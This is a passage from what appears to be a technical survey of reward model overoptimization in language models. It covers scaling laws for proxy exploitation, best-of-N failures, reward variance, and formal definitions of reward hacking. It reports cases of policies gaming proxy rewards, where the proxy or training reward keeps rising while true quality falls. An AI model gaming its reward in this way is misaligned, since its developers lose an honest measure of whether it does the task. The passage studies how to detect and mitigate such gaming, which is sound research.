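*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model doesn't need accurate preference probabilities, because ranking outputs correctly is enough for several kinds of optimization. Tan and colleagues made the same argument about ranking designs.

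### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized too hard against a reward model trained on comparisons. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

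They used two optimizers. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. To measure how far either one had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the new policy favors responses that the old one rarely wrote. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

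$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimizer. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

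Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and slowed its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A penalty on the KL divergence worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The policies exploited the proxies even though the proxies were trained with a ranking loss and every comparison was correct. A ranking loss alone therefore doesn't prevent exploitation. Since all the proxies learned from comparisons, the experiment can't show whether regression on the gold scores would have done better or worse.

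Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors would make the gold score lower than predicted but would not make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, which creates a false peak like the one in the one-dimensional example.

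Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### Measurements in current models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, ran best-of-$N$ with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. A linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained at least 97 percent of the variation in this peak score. Such growth is very slow, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 percent over the whole range. The fit was almost as good when random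 noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$, its gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The proof would still work if the policy knew the exact scores of those $2M$ responses, so the gain in this model is limited by which responses the data cover. Learning their order instead of their values reduces the gain only a little, because with enough data, comparisons can come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound. But the theory assumes that responses are independent, so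 that one carries no information about another, and therefore leaves out extrapolation, which causes false peaks.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that read two stories and name the better one. They trained policies on these verdicts and used a larger gold judge to give each policy an Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses. In one run, a policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By the same step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had reached 542.

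Training with more accurate judges often produced worse policies. At every size tested, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that only gave an answer. But policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, and the gold judge was itself answer-only, which may have biased its ratings toward policies trained with answer-only judges. When a different model compared some of the best stories, those from the answer-only policies won just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line, so a high gold rating did not guarantee good writing.

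Policies can also exploit rewards that don't come from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72 percent.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

Best-of-$N$ sampling is the clearest case for the argument that order is enough, because it ignores everything else about the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write $Q(u)$ for the average true reward of responses at quantile $u$ of the reward model's ranking, with $u = 1$ at the top. The expected true reward of the selected response is then

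$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves $V_N$ unchanged. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_N$ can fall as $N$ grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere, so with a perfect ranking it never falls. With an imperfect ranking, $V_N$ depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses as $N$ grows. At $N = 64$, half of the selected responses come from roughly the top 1 percent by score.

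Misranking one response in 1,000 can be enough to make the expected true reward rise and then fall as $N$ grows. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of a policy's responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them perfectly. The remaining one in 1,000 has a true reward of 0, but the reward model ranks it above all the others. If a batch of $N$ responses contains one of these zero-reward responses, best-of-$N$ selects it. Otherwise it selects the best ordinary response, whose true reward averages $N/(N+1)$. The expected true reward is therefore $0.999^N \times N/(N+1)$.

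| $N$ | 1 | 4 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the batch contains a worthless response | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% | 98.3% |
| Expected true reward | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The reward model orders 99.8 percent of random pairs correctly, yet its regret, the shortfall from the best possible true reward, is about 0.98 at $N = 4{,}096$. This is the earlier conflict between average pairwise accuracy and the maximum, and the strength of the search determines when the error begins to matter. A trial with four responses per prompt would show almost no sign of the problem. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of their rankings, their results differ by at most $N\delta$ times the range of true rewards.

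Their simulations include a less contrived failure, in which the reward model makes larger errors on bad responses than on good ones. In one such case, the true reward fell as $N$ grew even though the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83 percent.

On real data such failures were uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data from 2024 with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average response. With one reward model, correctness peaked at $N = 2$ and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at $N = 32$. With three others, best-of-$N$ was worse than picking a response at random. These results don't rule out failures at $N > 32$.

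Two remedies use information beyond the ranking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under stated conditions, that the true reward has at most one peak, and uses a sample of true rewards to find where to stop optimizing. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each response's score. This penalizes unfamiliar responses, much as conservative methods penalize distant designs. In its tests, as $N$ grew, the performance of plain best-of-$N$ rose and then fell, while the cautious version kept improving.

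### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write. If these responses all get nearly the same score, the scores provide little signal for favoring one over another, and training barely changes the policy.

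Suppose a policy writes responses A and B with a probability of 49.5 percent each, and a bad response C with a probability of 1 percent. One reward model scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them as 0.01, 0 and −1. Both rank the responses correctly, but in the simplest form of policy training, the second pushes A and B apart 100 times more slowly. Rescaling its scores to match the first model's range wouldn't help much, because the large gap is between B and C, which the policy rarely writes.

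Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times larger. The result holds for both the true reward and the proxy.

A second theorem, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response, shows that a more accurate reward model can raise the true reward more slowly than a less accurate one. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly. There is also a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but raises the true reward quickly, because it scores one good response far above all the rest. The earlier surrogate that was 1 at the best design and 0 everywhere else was useless for gradient ascent, but it would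 work well as a reward model here, provided that the policy writes the best response often enough for it to appear during training.

Razin and colleagues used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps in true reward between responses without changing their order. The table shows three of the trained proxies, the sixth proxy and the true reward, all normalized to the same scale.

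| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation means little, because there were few reward models and one was built to be accurate but slow. An average of variance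 and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, when the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

The optimizer can remove part of this problem. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to each prompt and standardizes their scores within the group, which cancels any common scale. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the gaps between scores completely. The best response in each group gets a weight of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a summarization test with an 8-billion-parameter policy, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward in only 100 steps. A language model judge preferred the summaries from this early version 52 percent of the time, close to a tie.

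This is direct evidence that the order of responses can be enough for training, as long as the optimizer sets its own spacing between them. Some of the speed may come from larger updates, though. With eight responses per prompt, GOPO's squared weights average 1.71, compared with 1 for standardized scores, and Choi and colleagues note that the larger updates also move the policy away from its starting point faster.

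### When two objectives can never conflict

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy would be safe under any optimizer. They call two objectives hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the objectives are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives the kitchen no value, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

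These examples involve fixed choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose at random, two objectives are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The same holds when only policies close to the best are allowed.

A reward model can rank individual responses correctly and still misrank random policies. Suppose that responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that always writes B has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1, while a policy that picks A or C with equal probability averages 1.5 on both. The second policy therefore ranks higher under the proxy reward, although its true reward is lower. To rank all random policies correctly, the reward model must also get the relative sizes of the gaps between responses right. Its scores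 can then differ from the true rewards only by a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt.

Such a conflict does no damage unless the optimizer moves from one policy to the other. An idealized optimizer with a KL penalty turns the starting policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi_b(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{b\,\hat r(x,y)}$, where a larger $b$ means a weaker penalty. As $b$ increases, the expected true reward on a prompt changes at the rate

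$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_b}(r, \hat r).$$

If $r$ and $\hat r$ put the responses in the same order, this covariance is never negative. On this path, a perfect ranker therefore can't lower the true reward, even if the gaps between its scores are wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the starting policy.

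Skalse and colleagues prove that finite sets of policies always have unhackable proxies whose ranking differs from the true reward's, though these proxies may have to treat some unequal policies as ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition that excludes sets of policies lying along a single line. Offline design is closer to the finite case because a search returns particular designs instead of a probability distribution over them. The coin-flip objection therefore doesn't apply to a surrogate that orders all designs correctly, but real surrogates don't do so far from their data.

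### Where better ranking does improve results

Despite these failures, reward models that rank better usually give better results when the optimization is mild. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where most tasks require picking the one correct response out of four. They then used each model to choose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between benchmark score and performance after selection was 0.87. Best-of-16 selection moves the policy by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, compared with up to about 10 in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

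Benchmark score was more weakly related to policy performance under reinforcement learning. Across 17 reward models, those with very low benchmark scores led to poor policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good ones. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built from different base models, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark.

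Rank accuracy can also help predict failure. In the public data that Gui and colleagues examined, low rank accuracy predicted where limiting $N$ would help, and did so almost as well as their own measure of the top of the ranking. Rank accuracy scored 0.972 and their measure 0.983, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A measure of average accuracy would miss an error confined to the extreme top, like the one in the example above, but these reward models mostly had broader faults.

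### From responses to designs

How far the optimizer can go is a more important difference between reward models and design surrogates than label noise. Noisy labels don't explain the exploitation, since the gold score fell even with the noiseless labels that Gao and colleagues used. Best-of-$N$ chooses only among responses that the starting policy writes. A KL penalty is less strict, but it discourages rare responses. Moving all the probability to a response that the starting policy writes once in 1,000 tries gives a KL divergence of $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9, and for one in a million the divergence is 13.8. Gradient ascent on a design surrogate has no such starting distribution, and nothing in the update itself keeps it close to plausible designs. In RaM, the short search seems to provide this protection, which fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that the KL penalty acted like early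 stopping.

The language-model results are not direct evidence about gradient matching, because the training methods described here use the reward model's scores for complete responses and not its gradient with respect to a response.

Developers of language models can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, which an offline search cannot do. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, but they did not test this.
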